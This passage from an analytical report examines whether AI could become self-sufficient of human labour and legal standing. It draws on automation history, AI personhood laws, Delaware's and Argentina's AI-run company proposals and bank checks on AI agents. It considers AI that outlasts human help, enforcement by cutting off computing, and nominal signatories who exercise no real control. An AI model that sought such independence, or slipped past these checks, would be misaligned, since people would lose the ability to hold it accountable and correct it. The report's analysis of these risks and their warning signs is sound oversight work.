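Technical difficulty would still matter, though experts can misjudge how much of it remains. In 2013, two researchers and a group of machine learning specialists judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and couriers. In 2016, Bessen pointed out that none of them had been fully automated. Either the experts were wrong about the technology, or other obstacles were substantial.

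Interdependence is probably the most serious of those other obstacles. AT&T controlled both its network and the factories that made its equipment, and it still needed decades to make everything work together. The AI supply chain belongs to thousands of separate companies, so a company that wants to make a part easier for robots to handle might need its suppliers and customers to make changes too. The US tax agency had a similar problem within a single organization when it computerized tax returns in the 1960s, because it had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from local branches to central offices.

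AI companies would have two advantages over AT&T. AI could do much of the redesign, and companies could design new plants for machines from the start, whereas AT&T had to keep its old network running while it changed. These advantages could shorten the delay a lot, though mostly at new plants.

The cost of automating small sites would still matter, though general-purpose robots would lower it because companies wouldn't have to develop special equipment for each site.

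### Sudden at each site, gradual across the country

A smooth national trend can consist of thousands of sudden changes. When a small city's telephone service was automated, operators usually stopped connecting local calls within a few minutes. AT&T automated larger cities one exchange at a time, and the change took 59 years across the country. Elevator operators could also leave a building gradually. Chicago magazine reports that the Fine Arts Building is automating its three elevators one by one.

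An industry's dependence on human labor ends more suddenly the more its sites need one another. Norfolk could have automatic local calls in 1919 even though Catalina didn't have them until 1978. If every call had required every telephone exchange, automatic service would have started everywhere at once in 1978. The AI supply chain is closer to this hypothetical case wherever only one or two sites make an essential part.

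None of the five changes removed human labor from the whole system. Some work moved to customers, since callers had to dial and passengers had to press the buttons. Bessen doesn't count such shifts as automation, and notes that self-service could even increase total labor. Other tasks moved to other employees. The electronics magazine ECN (2019) reports that receptionists and security guards took over greeting visitors and directing them to the right office.

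An AI running its own supply chain would still need repair work. AT&T's automatic exchanges needed technicians, and the new elevators in Chicago will need mechanics. The AI would not need anyone to greet visitors in the lobby, and it could dial its own calls.

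## Legal, financial and institutional steps that still need a person

Machines could in principle do every job in the AI supply chain, from mining copper to repairing the robots. That would end AI's dependence on human labor, but AI would still depend on people for legal standing. An AI system can't own land, answer a lawsuit or become a bank's customer in its own name, so a person or an organization has to do these things.

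### Where the rules require a person

The law calls anything that can hold rights and duties a legal person. Humans are legal persons, and so are companies.

| Step | What law or practice usually requires | What AI can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Owning property | An owner who is a legal person | Manage the property |
| Signing a contract | A legal person whom the contract binds | Negotiate and conclude the contract |
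| Opening a bank account | A human or company whose identity the bank has checked | Make payments for the customer |
| Going to court | A legal person who can sue and be sued | Prepare documents |
| Holding a license or permit | A responsible company, and for some work a qualified individual | Much of the licensed work |
| Buying controlled goods | A licensed buyer | Prepare the order |

Some of these rules apply directly to the supply chain. In the US, anyone who operates a nuclear reactor's controls needs a federal license. A mining company that wants to buy explosives must name the people responsible so the government can check their backgrounds. Other rules would matter little to an AI whose only goal was to keep running. Tennessee, for example, no longer lets developers advertise an AI system as a qualified mental health professional (LexBlog, 2026).

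### Legal personality in late 2026

No AI system anywhere has legal personality, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). But ships and cities are already legal persons, and under the dominant theory of legal personhood, as Liebman describes it in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), almost anything could be one if the law gave it rights or duties.

Several US states have moved to prevent this. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and laws in four of them, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's law forbids granting personhood to AI, and Utah's also forbids government bodies to recognize it. The other two laws only define "person", though the article describes all four as bans. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature removed a similar ban from its bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition. Tennessee's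 definition, from April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" in the state's code, according to a summary by the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

More laws against AI personhood may follow. Oklahoma's House passed a bill in March by 94 votes to 2, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from personhood. A Kentucky bill would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

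These laws change little for now, because AI had no legal rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI as a person, and the laws don't address whether AI could run a company, which is already a legal person.

### Contracts without a human at the keyboard

Software can make a valid contract without being a person. As *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) explains, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, and similar laws elsewhere accept contracts that software makes on people's behalf. If a company's purchasing system orders a pump with nobody watching, the company owes the money.

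The law of agency, which covers one party acting for another, requires both parties to be legal persons. Companies count as legal persons but AI systems don't, so an "AI agent" isn't an agent in the legal sense. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the current approach as tracing everything an AI system does back to a legal person, and ultimately to humans.

Some scholars want to give AI more legal standing. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", legal entities for AI agents that could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI that causes harm years after its owner has died. It compares the AI to a ship, which a court can arrest even if nobody can find the owner. A court could similarly seize the AI's funds or halt its software. *From Slaves to Synths* opposes new legal entities for AI, arguing that people could hide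 behind them to escape blame, whereas a company's decisions trace back to people.

### Companies that AI would manage

Scholars also debate whether software could control a company under existing law. Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, is considering a new type of company that software could control. Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an AI agent probably couldn't start an ordinary limited liability company there because of the "human touches" in the rules.

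The draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would let an AI agent be the legally recognized manager of an "artificial intelligence company". The company could own property and go to court at the agent's direction, according to an article in Fortune (2026) that Patibanda-Sanchez co-wrote. But the company would also have one member, an existing Delaware organization responsible for keeping enough capital in it. The member would have to name an individual as its contact and swear that it can shut the agent down. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide whether to admit each company to a test program that ends after 30 months.

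The plan is at an early stage. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on November 19 that nobody had yet introduced the bill. In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee had asked the governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

Argentina's government proposed a more ambitious change in May 2026, when it sent Congress a bill to create a "non-human corporation" that could exist without human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reported that even the most autonomous version in the draft needed a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it was formed. It also needed a human compliance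 officer wherever money-laundering rules applied.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei replied that a defined legal category would give regulators something to regulate. A response to Harari on the government's website, Presidencia de la Nación, added that the riskier an activity is, the more important it is to identify the assets behind it. That is a reasonable argument about compensating victims, but a weaker one about deterrence, because losing assets deters an AI only if it needs them for its goals.

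In August, the government said that every such company would need a responsible person or organization after all, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). The bill was then still in a Senate committee.

### How banks treat AI agents

Banks have long had to verify that a person or company is who they claim to be, a requirement called "know your customer". American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* describes how banks are extending these checks to "know your agent", though the agent doesn't become the customer. According to an expert quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, a bank needs to confirm that it is dealing with the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, and that the agent has permission.

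The bank SouthState's *Why banks must validate the identity of AI agents* similarly recommends tying every agent to an accountable entity and treating the agent as a "digital representative" under existing rules. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce Pushes ‘Know Your Human’ Into Verification Processes* describes the same problem for payment firms, which need to find out whether a payment reflects verified human intent. Banks can't always tell yet, because a payment by a customer's software can look just like one by the customer.

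### A missing signature and a missing repair

A cooling pump that nobody repairs eventually stops, regardless of the law. Unless someone with legal standing orders a new one, the supplier may refuse to ship it or the bank may block the payment. But these refusals depend on people, or on systems that people control, to apply the rule. If everyone vanished, the new pump would still be in the warehouse, and nobody would object if a robot took it.

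Legal steps therefore don't belong on the list of essential tasks in Cotra's test. Suppose AI's supply chain has 1,000 physical tasks and 20 legal steps. AI that had lost all human help would have to do only the physical tasks. If it operated among people, it would need the legal steps too, so it could be self-sufficient and still be legally unable to buy equipment such as a pump.

Legal rules can still affect when AI becomes self-sufficient, because the robots, mines and chip plants have to be in place before people leave. To build them, someone has to buy land, borrow money and get permits. If refused permits delay the only robot-run chip plant by three years, they could also delay self-sufficiency by three years, even though AI would never need a permit afterwards.

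Physical dependence also makes the legal rules easier to enforce. AI Frontiers suggests that a judge could punish a lawbreaking AI by cutting off its access to computing. This works well while people run the data centers and power plants. If AI could maintain its own, enforcement would probably require force, even if the law hadn't changed. So if AI stopped depending on human labor, its dependence on legal standing could weaken at the same time.

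### Rules that societies can keep on purpose

One view is that legal steps are weak links that can last as long as people want them to. A better robot can take over a repair, but only a legislature or a court can make an AI a legal person, however capable it becomes. Legislatures can also require human steps that technology has made unnecessary.

In 2026, California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they relied on one primarily, a human would have to corroborate its output. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, reported in mid-September that the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. A law like this adds to the list of tasks that need a person, contrary to the threshold claim's second premise.

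If this view is right, AI that operates among people would still need them after machines had taken over the last physical task, until lawmakers changed the rules. Dependence could then end abruptly, since a new law takes effect on a fixed date, though the public would usually see it coming. It could also end gradually, with one country acting at a time or rights building up slowly. Companies, for example, already had many legal powers when the US Supreme Court affirmed their right to free speech in 2010. In 2014 the court ruled that privately held companies also have a right to exercise religion, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) recounts.

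Competition for business gives governments a reason to loosen these rules. Argentina's government hoped to attract AI businesses that would rather not have a human board, and other governments may make the same offer. So far, political pressure against loosening the rules has been stronger. Argentina gave up on fully autonomous companies within three months, and the state bills against AI personhood have passed by wide margins. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on those bills, found almost no organized opposition to them.

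### Rules that one willing person can satisfy

On the other view, these steps are formalities, because a rule can require a person without requiring that person to control anything. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who lets a team of AI agents run a startup without oversight. The company still has a human founder, but it may be hard to hold that person liable for the agents' decisions. Quinn describes a real experiment along these lines at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, where an AI agent called Luna has managed stock and prices and hired employees since April.

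How much human work a rule requires depends mostly on whether the person has to think. Suppose AI systems make a million decisions a year that each need human approval. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each decision, the work takes about 80 full-time employees. If they spend ten seconds, one or two employees are enough, though they would have little control over the decisions.

People who only sign are also easy to replace, because almost any adult can sign a form, while a chip plant may have very few technicians who understand a certain machine. Like the key holder in the earlier factory example, a signatory is essential under the rules but doesn't limit growth. Granting or denying AI legal personhood might not make much difference either, since AI Frontiers concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth and political power without it.

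On this view, legal standing has almost no effect on the threshold claim, which depends on the physical tasks alone. This is convincing for signatures but much less so for a licensed reactor operator, who is trained to recognize a bad instruction and has the authority to refuse it. A society that wanted to keep a real weak link would therefore have to require people with enough knowledge and time to refuse bad instructions, and accept slower, more expensive production.

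Even formalities leave records, though. An AI-run company that applied for permits to build a power station, a chip plant and a robot factory would have to tell several government offices what it was building, and someone would have to sign the applications. Output and employment figures may give little warning of AI's independence, so these records could be some of the best warning people get.
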